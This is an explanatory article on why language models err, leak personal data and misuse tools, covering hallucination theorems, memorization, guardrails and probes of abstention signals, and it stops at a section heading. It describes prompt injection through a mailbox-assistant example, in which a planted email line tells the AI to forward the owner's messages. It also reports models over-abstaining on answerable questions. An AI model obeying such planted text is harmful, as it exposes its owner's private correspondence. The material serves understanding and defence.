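# Why large language models are unreliable for factual accuracy, privacy and safe tool use without added guardrails

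## How language models work, where they fail and what counts as a guardrail

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. These models run chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude and, increasingly, assistants that search the web, edit files or send messages for their users. They write fluently on almost any subject, even when what they write is false. They can also reveal personal information, and a model with access to other software can delete a file or send a message against its user's wishes. Developers respond with guardrails, a loose term for anything that keeps a model's output or actions within limits.

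OWASP (2026), a community that publishes lists of common software flaws, includes these weaknesses in its ranking of the ten most critical risks in applications that run on language models. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in text that the model reads, ranks first. Disclosure of sensitive information is second, and "excessive agency", roughly too much freedom to act, is third. Misinformation is also on the list.

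### Tokens, training and the context window

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may take several. Developers fix the vocabulary in advance: gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, uses 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). For any stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. Software then picks a token (either the likeliest, or one at random in proportion to the probabilities), adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text of n tokens is the product of these steps:

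p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". After "My neighbour's dog was born on", it spreads over many dates. The procedure still picks one, and the two finished sentences don't show this difference in probability.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. In the first stage, pretraining, an algorithm runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of whichever token came next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025) reports that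 Meta pretrained the model on about 40 trillion tokens, including public Instagram and Facebook posts. Pretraining text does not label statements as true or false, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) links this to later errors.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, or they let it generate answers and adjust its weights to favour those that score well. The scores may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from automatic checks. A model also learns most of its protective behaviours during post-training, such as refusing certain requests or answering "I don't know".

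Using a model doesn't normally change its weights, so it can take this morning's news or a particular user into account only through its context window, which is all the text it reads before producing its next output. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares this to working memory and lists what fills it: the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the conversation so far, documents, images, tool descriptions and tool results. Anthropic's current models take up to a million tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages, which could hold much of many people's correspondence.

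### How a model sends an email

An agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in steps. For example, an agent might be able to read its owner's mailbox, search the web and send email. The owner might ask it to tell a supplier that Thursday's delivery can go ahead.

1. The application sends the model this request, together with a description of each tool and the details each one needs.
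2. The model outputs a tool call: a piece of structured text with the name of the mail tool, a recipient, a subject line and a message.
3. The application's own code extracts those details and sends the email.
4. The result, perhaps a confirmation or an error message, goes into the context window, and the model produces either another tool call or a closing reply to the owner.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". Other software runs the tools, either the customer's application or, for some tools such as web search, Anthropic's servers. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes much the same division of labour. Because other software stands between the model's text and the action, developers can add a check there. This arrangement also puts everything a tool returns, including an email from a stranger, in the same context window as the owner's instructions.

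### False statements

A hallucination is usually understood as a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. A model can misrepresent its source or get facts about the world wrong, and these are separate errors. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines faithfulness as consistency with a given source, even if the source is wrong, and factuality as agreement with the real world, regardless of the source.

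If an email puts a meeting on 14 March and the mailbox assistant reports 14 May, the report is unfaithful to the email. If the sender mistyped the date and the assistant repeats it, the report is faithful but false. If the mailbox's owner asks who founded a supplier's company and the assistant invents a name without searching, the answer is factually wrong, but no source at hand contradicts it. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, divide factual errors into claims that contradict established knowledge and fabrications that no evidence can confirm. Fabrications often take more work to catch, because a checker can only search for supporting evidence and fail to find it.

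Many papers use another pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the supplied text, as when a model summarizes an article about the US drug regulator approving an Ebola vaccine and writes that the regulator rejected it. An extrinsic hallucination is a claim that the supplied text neither supports nor contradicts. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces several competing definitions, including one that judges extrinsic hallucinations against the pretraining text and another that treats hallucination and factual error as separate concepts. Hallucination rates from different papers can therefore measure different things.

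Even with an agreed definition of hallucination, the hallucination rate depends on which questions are in the denominator. If a model is asked 100 questions, gets 40 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on the other 30 (declines to answer or says that it does not know), its wrong answers are 30% of all questions, 43% of the questions it attempted and 50% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Any of these figures could be reported as its hallucination rate. Calibration is a separate property that describes how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. A model can be well calibrated and know very little, provided its confidence is low where its answers are poor.

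### Personal data

The personal information a model reveals can come from its training or from its use. Pretraining text contains names, addresses and telephone numbers from the open web. Memorization means that a model holds information about a particular training text, which makes the product given earlier unusually high for that text. Extraction means getting the model to output the text. In the mailbox example, the assistant might draft a letter containing a stranger's real telephone number that appears neither in the owner's mail nor in any search result.

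The other source is the information people give a model, or let it read, while they use it. Here privacy usually depends on where information goes, not on whether it is secret in itself. Under the view of privacy known as contextual integrity, information should flow only where the norms of its original setting allow. Suppose a colleague emails to ask whether the owner of a mailbox is free on Tuesday, and the owner's AI assistant replies that the owner has an appointment at an oncology clinic. The clinic's email belonged in the mailbox, and the assistant had permission to read it, but the reply reveals the appointment to someone neither the clinic nor the owner meant to tell. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the reasons agents make such disclosures easier: they draw on many data sources, keep information from one session to the next and act with permissions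 their users have delegated.

Stored conversations can also be exposed without the model's involvement, for example when an intruder breaks into a provider's servers or a court orders the provider to keep its records. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, report that as of September 2025 the major providers trained on consumers' conversations by default, and that Anthropic had lengthened its retention from 30 days to five years for consumers who did not opt out. This year's chat can therefore become part of next year's training text. Mireshghallah and Li also count it as a privacy harm when a model guesses someone's age or location from innocent-looking material or gathers scattered public facts about one person, though it can do both without leaking anything confidential.

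### Actions through tools

A tool can do harm without an attacker if the model makes a mistake. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to forward an invoice to Anna in accounts. The request is ambiguous because the address book lists two Annas, but the assistant does not ask which one the owner means. It generates a tool call naming the Anna who works for a competitor, and the application sends her the invoice as specified.

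An attacker can also cause a model to misuse its tools through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the model will read so that the model treats it as an instruction. For example, an incoming email might contain, below an ordinary enquiry, a line telling any AI assistant to forward the last ten messages to a certain address. A human reader would easily see that a stranger wrote this, but a model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, according to an OWASP observation cited in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for language models. Developers try to train models to separate the two. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank conflicting instructions by source, with the system prompt at the top and tool output at the bottom. But this learned tendency can fail on wording that training did not cover.

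A model's own mistakes and its failures under attack need different measurements. A tester can estimate how often a model makes mistakes on ordinary tasks. But an attacker can try many wordings and keep the one that works, so a low failure rate against a fixed set of attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The mailbox assistant is vulnerable to such attacks because it has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. If a planted instruction succeeds, the result is both a tool failure and a breach of privacy.

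### Built-in and external guardrails

*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "rails" that training embeds in a model from programmable ones that a developer adds when the model runs. A built-in guardrail is a protective behaviour stored in the model's weights, such as abstaining when unsure, refusing to give out a private address or ignoring commands in a web page. An external guardrail is a protection outside the model. It may be retrieval, which puts relevant documents into the context window before the model answers, or a filter, often a second model, that inspects inputs and outputs. Other external guardrails are permission rules, such as requiring the owner to approve any email to a new address, and sandboxes, which are closed environments where a bad command cannot reach real files.

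*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes a trade-off between how much a guardrail covers and how strong a guarantee it gives. Post-training affects everything a model does but can sample only a small fraction of the situations the model will meet. A software-enforced rule against sending email to outside addresses holds whatever the model outputs, but it does nothing about a wrong date in a message to a colleague. Rebedea and colleagues recommend using embedded and programmable rails together.

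Some cases fall on both sides of the division. An instruction in the system prompt, such as "never reveal medical information", comes from outside the model, but it works only to the extent that post-training has made the model follow such instructions. Web search can serve as a guardrail for facts, because the assistant can look up the supplier's founder instead of producing a name from its weights. But it is also another tool, and it brings strangers' text into the context window.

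Whether language models are unreliable "without added guardrails" depends on what counts as added. If everything after pretraining counts, the claim is close to trivial, because it concerns base models that hardly anyone uses as assistants. If only external guardrails count, the claim is a substantial one about finished models, and it could be true of one model or weakness and false of another. Developers' own documents tend to support this stronger claim. Meta states that large language models "are not designed to be deployed in isolation" and should run inside a system with additional guardrails as required. OpenAI warns that businesses using gpt-oss will in some contexts need extra safeguards to match the protections around its own products. These are statements about intended use, not measurements, and they also pass some responsibility to the customer. They do show why the same model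 can have different protections depending on how it is deployed. A person who opens ChatGPT gets a model with web access and content filters already around it, while a company that downloads gpt-oss gets the weights and has to build the rest.

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Theory can establish that certain errors must occur under stated assumptions, but not how often a given product will make them. Measurements of a model's internal activity can show whether it contains signs of uncertainty that the answer omits. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, allow a fair comparison of models on those tasks. Privacy experiments can prove that data can be extracted or improperly disclosed, usually under conditions the experimenter chose. Simulated workplaces give an agent a mock mailbox and mock colleagues, so researchers can observe damaging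 actions without real harm.

These tests all take place under controlled conditions, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release results do not reliably predict how a system performs in the world. Studies of everyday use narrow the gap by examining questions people actually ask. Incident reports document real harm, but they cannot give a rate without a count of the occasions on which nothing went wrong. Most of this evidence concerns a model in a single configuration, with whatever protections it happened to have. Measuring a guardrail's effect requires running the same model on the same tasks with and without the guardrail.

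## What theory predicts about false statements, memorized data and planted instructions

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a base model can produce false statements even if it was trained only on true ones. Their *Nature* paper revises the preprint on hallucination that OpenAI released in September 2025. Its theorem about pretraining explains where false statements come from, and its argument about scoring is meant to explain why post-training has not eliminated them.

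### From judging text to generating it

The theorem connects generating text with judging it. It considers a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts, V, and errors, E, where |V| and |E| are the number of texts in each. It assumes that every training text is valid. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a text it generates belongs to E.

Now set up a classification test called "is it valid". Half the items are valid texts that occur with the same probabilities as in the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. A language model can serve as the classifier. For each text, compute the probability the model assigns to it, and label the text valid if that probability exceeds 1/|E|. Write err_iiv for the share of test items that this procedure mislabels. Every language model then satisfies

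err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The correction |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The correction δ measures miscalibration on the set of texts to which the model assigns a probability greater than 1/|E|. It is the gap between how often the model generates texts from this set and how often they occur in the training distribution.

The factor of two arises because valid texts and errors each make up half the test. If the classifier labels an error as valid, that error adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv, because all errors are equally likely in the test. The model generates the same text with probability above 1/|E|, so the error adds at least twice as much to err. If the classifier labels valid texts as errors, the model must be giving those texts low probabilities. Suppose such texts make up 30% of the training distribution, and so add 15 percentage points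 to err_iiv. A calibrated model also generates low-probability texts 30% of the time. Valid low-probability texts can make up at most |V|/|E| of its output, so nearly all of that 30% must be errors.

The bound can be very close to the model's actual error rate. Suppose the training text never gives a plumber's date of birth, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Each has probability 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date exceeds the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound therefore puts the model's error rate at 1 − 1/364 or more, and the actual rate is 364/365. Both are about 99.7%.

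A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. It puts all its probability on a sentence that is rare in real text, so δ is close to one and the bound drops to about zero. In general, a model must be miscalibrated in this sense to avoid errors on facts it has no way of learning.

Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration. It minimizes a loss, the average of −log p(x) over the training texts, where p(x) is the probability the model gives to text x. Suppose the model generates its high-probability texts 60% of the time, although they make up only 50% of the training distribution. Scaling their probabilities down a little, and the others up to compensate, would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the steepness of the loss with respect to this scaling. A model at a local minimum therefore has a δ of about zero, provided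 it is flexible enough to make this adjustment. The preprint from OpenAI reproduces measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions that fit this account. The model was well calibrated after pretraining, and reinforcement learning then made its calibration worse. By this theorem, a model must give up some calibration to avoid making things up, so the change is not necessarily damage.

### Facts that appear once

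The general bound becomes more concrete for arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern. Spelling has rules that a model can learn from other words, whereas nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by N.

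Facts that appear only once matter because they help estimate how many facts are missing. Alan Turing devised the estimator, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet recorded is about 20%. In the same way, birthdays that appear once in the training text indicate how many birthdays it omits. A model may have memorized the birthdays that appear once, but the predicted errors concern people whose birthdays are missing from the text.

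If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining text, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound depends on the size of the data. With a billion examples, the corrections for m and N each subtract roughly half a percentage point, leaving a bound of about 19%. With a million examples, the correction for N alone is almost 12 points, and the bound falls below 8%.

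The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also proves that a calibrated model can have an error rate at most slightly above the singleton rate. The algorithm that achieves this memorizes every answer in the training data, abstains exactly as often as the training data does, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Abstentions in the training text therefore do not eliminate errors, because a calibrated model learns to say "I don't know" at a certain rate and guesses in the remaining cases.

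These results rest on the idealized assumptions that the training data contains no errors, that each fact has only one wording, and that the training questions follow the same distribution as users' questions. Kalai and colleagues expect real data to produce more errors than the bound. The singleton rate also doesn't explain every error. Invented references are a notorious kind of hallucination, yet few books and articles should be singletons, because they tend to appear in many places, such as personal pages, catalogues and other works' references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself causes these errors, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

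They give a clearer example of a poor model, the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. The right ending for "She lost it and was completely out of" is "her mind", and for "He lost it and was completely out of" it is "his mind". In both cases a trigram model uses only the last two words, "out of", so it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

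### A test with film facts and invented biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the predicted link between false statements and facts that appear only once in the training data. The paper was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2026. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained these models on film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A bigram model can easily join an actor from one film to the director of another. Miao and Kearns changed how often facts repeated, which varied the share that appeared once from 0% to 100%. As that share increased, the share of false statements in the models' output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

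The hallucination rate rose with the share of facts that appear once, as predicted, but with a slope of a half rather than one. This is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose. But it means that the share of facts that appear once is not enough to calculate a model's hallucination rate. Miao and Kearns also found that the numerical relationship changed with the type of model and the data, and they treat it as qualitative.

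They then fine-tuned four small language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on synthetic biographies. Again, the models hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. To make a model miscalibrated on purpose, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in the training of the smaller T5 model, and its hallucination rate dropped by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, although it would have kept improving without the repetition. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.

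This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, though it comes from models far smaller than any current assistant and from facts that fit a template. It is also not entirely independent, because the paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology, which match the initials and affiliations of Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who devised the theory. The remedy also has a privacy drawback, since models memorize repeated text more easily.

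### Why post-training might not remove the errors

The theorem does not imply that a finished assistant must guess. In a talk on the OpenAI work, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. Kalai and colleagues blame the hallucination that remains on the way developers score their models.

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a probability c of being right. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Answering then earns c points on average and abstaining earns zero, so a guess never scores worse. If each wrong answer instead costs L points, answering earns

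c − L · (1 − c)

on average. This is positive only when c exceeds L/(1 + L). With a penalty of one point, a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of three raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of nine raises it to 90%.

Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. O4-mini is ahead on accuracy, but if each wrong answer loses a point, it scores −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth might rate "I don't know" below an answer containing factual errors. They propose that benchmarks state the penalty in each question. In an experiment they report, a technique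 that reduces errors raised scores after this change, whereas it had lowered them before.

The arithmetic is correct, but whether it explains the behaviour of real assistants is less certain, because that depends on how developers use benchmark scores. A developer can set its own penalties during post-training, whatever the public leaderboards reward. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on 63% of the questions. The direct test would be to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules, which Kalai and colleagues did not do. Another difficulty, described in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is that training a model to say "I don't know" can also make it withhold answers it could have given correctly.

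### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) go much further in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, arguing that no training method, prompt or architecture can eliminate hallucination. They count any difference between a model's output and the correct answer as a hallucination. Their argument uses diagonalization, the technique Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

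1. Number all the models in some list that a computer could produce, and number all the possible questions.
2. Define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on.
3. Every model on the list is now wrong at least once.

A small change makes every model wrong infinitely often. For every n, the correct answer to question n must differ from the answers that the first n models give to it.

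The proof shows that for any model there is some possible set of correct answers on which it fails, but it doesn't show that the questions people actually ask are like this, or how often a model will fail. Xu and colleagues name some real problems that are too hard for current models, such as listing every string of length n over a two-letter alphabet, where the number of steps doubles each time n increases by one. But few people would consider an unfinished list the kind of hallucination that worries them.

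Xu and colleagues nonetheless conclude that without guardrails, knowledge bases or human control, language models "cannot be used automatically in any safety-critical decision-making". That may be sound advice, but the theorem is a weak reason for it because the same reasoning applies to ordinary software. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers only a system's inputs and outputs and notes that it makes no difference whether the system is neural or rule-based inside. Any program that has to answer yes or no to every question in a sufficiently rich part of mathematics will get some wrong. Engineers still use software in aircraft and hospitals because they restrict what it has to do.

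Restricting the task is also the main reply to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. The preprint from OpenAI describes a trivial counterexample, a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The preprint concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, and that their theorem does not apply to a model that receives outside information about the correct answers, for example by retrieval.

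Imamura shows that in some domains, a system that never errs must abstain on some questions that have a settled answer. One such domain is any consistent formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic with addition and multiplication. Some statements in the theory are provable, some are refutable, and some are neither. No program can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain or give any answer on the rest. This limit does not apply to simpler domains, such as arithmetic with addition alone, where an algorithm can in principle settle every question, or to tasks like looking up who founded a supplier's company. Imamura is clear that this is a worst-case result with no bearing on how often deployed models err.

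Another group of proofs concerns a trade-off between validity and breadth. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) imagine an adversary who reveals the strings of an unknown language one at a time. A "language" here is any set of valid strings, such as the set of true statements. The learner knows only that the language is on a possibly infinite list. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that the learner can always reach a point after which every new string it produces is valid. This was surprising because E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had already shown that for most such lists, no learner can work out which language it is seeing.

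Their learner achieves validity by becoming cautious. Suppose the examples so far are 8, 24 and 40, and the unknown rule is "multiples of 8", "multiples of 4" or "even numbers". A learner that produces only multiples of 8 is always right, but if the rule is "even numbers", it leaves out most of the valid answers. A learner that tries 12 can cover more of the valid answers, but it is wrong if the rule is "multiples of 8".

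Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that for most lists of languages no next-token generator can achieve both validity and full breadth, even with unlimited examples. The idea behind the proof is that a generator whose possible outputs exactly matched the language would reveal which language it was, and Gold and Angluin had shown that this cannot be learned from examples alone. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for learners that must also produce strings promptly. A learner with breadth can minimize hallucination in that setting but cannot eliminate it.

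Breadth is a demanding requirement in the theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues, because the generator must be able to produce every valid string it has not yet seen. An assistant does not need to be able to state every truth, and users would gladly give up some truths in exchange for fewer falsehoods. Kalavasis and colleagues also prove that the conflict between breadth and avoiding invalid strings disappears if the learner sees invalid strings labelled as such. They take this as support for post-training, in which people or automatic checks mark some answers as bad. In practice, that feedback covers only a tiny part of what a model might be asked, so the proof does not show that any particular training run removes the conflict.

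A model proven to make infinitely many errors can still be very reliable. There are infinitely many possible questions, and those the model gets wrong could together account for one in a billion of the questions people ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this point in its title. The proofs rule out a system that answers everything and is never wrong, but they allow one that answers most things, is rarely wrong and abstains on the rest. Building such a system requires some way of telling which answers are likely to be wrong, and the theorems don't establish whether a model contains such a signal.

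### Memorizing rare examples

Facts that appear once also matter for privacy. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2020) seeks to explain why successful models fit even their oddest training examples. Its theorem concerns classifiers, which attach labels to inputs. Suppose an app learns to name birds from a million labelled photographs, and only one shows a hoopoe. The app cannot determine from this data whether that photograph was a fluke or whether about one in every million future photographs will also show a hoopoe. If it doesn't learn the label, it will mislabel any future hoopoes.

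Feldman measures memorization by comparing training with and without the example:

mem = Pr[correct label, example in training set] − Pr[correct label, example left out]

For the hoopoe this is close to one, because nothing else in the data reveals the bird's name. The theorem then puts a price on failing to fit examples like this. On average over the problems a learner might face,

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ · (expected number of once-seen examples the model gets wrong)

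where τ is the expected frequency of a case that turned up exactly once in the training data. In a long-tailed distribution, with a few common cases and a great many rare ones, τ is of the order of one divided by the number of training examples. That is tiny for any one example, but there may be very many of them. If 200,000 of the million photographs show one-off species, each with a true frequency of one in a million, a model that learns none of those labels loses up to 20 percentage points of accuracy. Near-optimal accuracy then requires memorization. Where rare cases hardly ever recur, τ is much smaller and memorizing them gains little.

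Methods that limit memorization therefore tend to reduce accuracy, especially on rare cases and small groups. This makes privacy harder to protect. But a classifier memorizing a label is very different from a chatbot reciting somebody's address, and the evidence that language models sometimes recite their training text comes from experiments. The theorem also assumes that the developer wants near-optimal accuracy on everything. A developer may not need a model to know private telephone numbers, and can remove them from the training text without making the model worse at answering questions users ought to ask.

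Rare facts cause the problem in both theories, but no theorem connects the two. Kalai and colleagues use facts seen once to estimate how many were never seen, and so how often a calibrated model will invent an answer. Feldman calculates what a model loses by not fitting the examples it saw only once. The algorithm in the *Nature* supplement keeps its errors down partly by memorizing every answer it has seen, including personal ones. If a developer deletes a rare personal detail from the training data, the model can no longer reveal it, but a calibrated base model will make up a substitute when somebody asks. An invented criminal record may be no better for the person it describes than a leaked address, and only abstention avoids both harms.

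### One sequence of tokens

No comparable theorem covers prompt injection, but the way models read text explains why developers cannot simply rule out such attacks by design. The system prompt, the owner's request and a stranger's email reach the mailbox assistant as one sequence of tokens. Nothing in the calculation of the next token stops words in the email from making the model more likely to call a tool that forwards the owner's messages.

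Applications mark where each source begins, usually with special tokens, and can strip fake markers from incoming text. But the markers are also input, and they have an effect only because the model was trained to respond to them. A planted instruction in plain English can work without a fake marker.

Older software has solved a similar problem. A web shop can send its database a command with a blank in it, then send the customer's entry for that blank separately. If a customer fills in the surname box with a command to delete all the records, the database stores the text as a surname instead of running it, because commands and data arrive through different channels.

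A strict separation of this kind would make an assistant much less useful. Its owner may ask it to "deal with whatever Anna needs", and then the instructions it should follow are in Anna's email. A request to send the latest invoice may be legitimate in one message and an attack in another with the same wording, depending on who sent it and what the owner would want. The model therefore has to judge each case, and it can judge wrongly.

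The argument implies that the model itself offers no guarantee against planted instructions. Successful attacks may still be rare, since a model might learn very well to give little weight to instructions in tool results. The missing guarantee matters mainly because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so a hundred near-copies of the same message may all fail, while an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than 63%.

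### Small errors over many steps

The same arithmetic applies to an agent's own mistakes. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the agent gets each one right with 99% probability, the steps are independent, and a single mistake spoils the result. The chance of success is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An agent with an error rate that would be excellent for a chatbot thus fails nearly two tasks in three. To finish 90% of such tasks, it would have to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

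Each of the assumptions is questionable. Mistakes may cluster in a few tasks. In the extreme case, an agent that gets every step wrong on one task in a hundred and makes no mistakes on the others has an average success rate of 99% both per step and per task. Mistakes can also cause more mistakes, because the model's output goes back into its context window. If the assistant misreads a delivery date at step 3, it may book a van, notify the warehouse and answer the supplier using the wrong date. Hu and colleagues argue that when an agent's confidence doesn't match its competence, one bad decision carries over into later steps and can prevent the agent from correcting earlier errors.

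The most doubtful assumption is that a single mistake ruins the whole task. When a program fails to run, for example, the agent can read the error message and try again. If an agent repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and the chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. The 37% figure therefore illustrates the risk of long tasks without checks, but it is a poor forecast for any particular agent.

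Whether a mistake can be repaired depends on the action. The assistant can correct a wrong figure in a draft any time before the draft goes out. Once it has sent the invoice to the wrong Anna, noticing the mistake is little help. A check before an irreversible step, such as asking the owner to approve a new recipient, can therefore prevent harm that later checking could not undo.

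## Evidence from inside the model that it can tell when it does not know

Experiments that examine models' internal activity have found clear signs that a model lacks the answer when a question is unanswerable or concerns an unfamiliar name. They are much less successful at detecting false answers about familiar subjects. When a model invents a date of birth despite such a sign, developers could train it to act on the sign or build a detector that reads it. Without a sign, somebody has to supply the missing information or check the answer from outside.

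### Reading and changing activations

A model represents each token of a question as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list through a few dozen layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block called an MLP, which transforms the information at a single token. These components add their outputs to a running total, and the final total determines the probability of each possible next token.

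A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, gave two models passages with questions, half of which the passage did not answer. At a chosen layer, they computed

v = average activations (unanswerable) − average activations (answerable)

and classified a new question as unanswerable if its activations lay far enough along the direction v. This caught 83.6% of unanswerable questions in Llama 3 8B and 81.9% in Gemma 3 12B. On datasets that had played no part in computing v, the figure fell by only 7.4% on average, compared with 30.2% for a conventional classifier.

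A probe can also detect information that the model never uses, so researchers alter the activations and see whether the output changes. When Lavi and colleagues added a large enough multiple of v, the models abstained in 96% of cases. When they removed v, the models tended to answer even if the passage was insufficient. The direction therefore affects behaviour, but the forum post *Abstention geometry* warns that an "unanswerable" direction might actually track something correlated with answerability, such as plausibility.

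Probes are usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a probe's score correctly ranks a randomly chosen answerable question against a randomly chosen unanswerable one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports probes that read the activations before the model produces any tokens. They separated facts the model knew from facts it got wrong in all eight attempts with an AUROC of 0.953 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.923 in Gemma 4 12B and 0.890 in Gemma 4 31B. Using the length of the question or the popularity of its subject instead gave at most 0.60. The comparison excludes facts that a model gets right only some of the time, which are probably harder to classify.

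### The decision to answer

If models contain these signals, why do they still answer? Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the moment just before the first token of the reply. They defined a commit-abstain margin for each question x:

Δ(x) = z_c*(x) − z_a*(x)

Here z is a token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The token a* is the highest-scoring of 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" or "Unclear", and c* is the highest-scoring of all other tokens. A margin of zero or more predicts that the model will answer. With a margin of 3, for example, c* is about 20 times as likely as a*, because e³ ≈ 20. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

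Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion weights, on 1,000 questions from each of three sets. The unanswerable questions in KUQ are about unsolved problems and future events, those in SQuAD 2.0 are about something the given passage does not contain, and those in MuSiQue need several documents, one of which is missing. The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913, but it still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. That rate ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

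Nguyen and colleagues are only partly right to call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge. An AUROC of 0.811 means that the margin ranks about 19% of pairs wrongly, so no cut-off could separate the two groups cleanly. The models also abstained on nearly 30% of the answerable questions. Qwen 3.5 9B did best on the unanswerable questions but abstained on 45% of the answerable ones. Ministral 3 14B abstained on only 9% of the answerable questions but answered 36% of the unanswerable ones. Some of the difference between models therefore comes from how readily they abstain on any question.

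### Which components produce the decision

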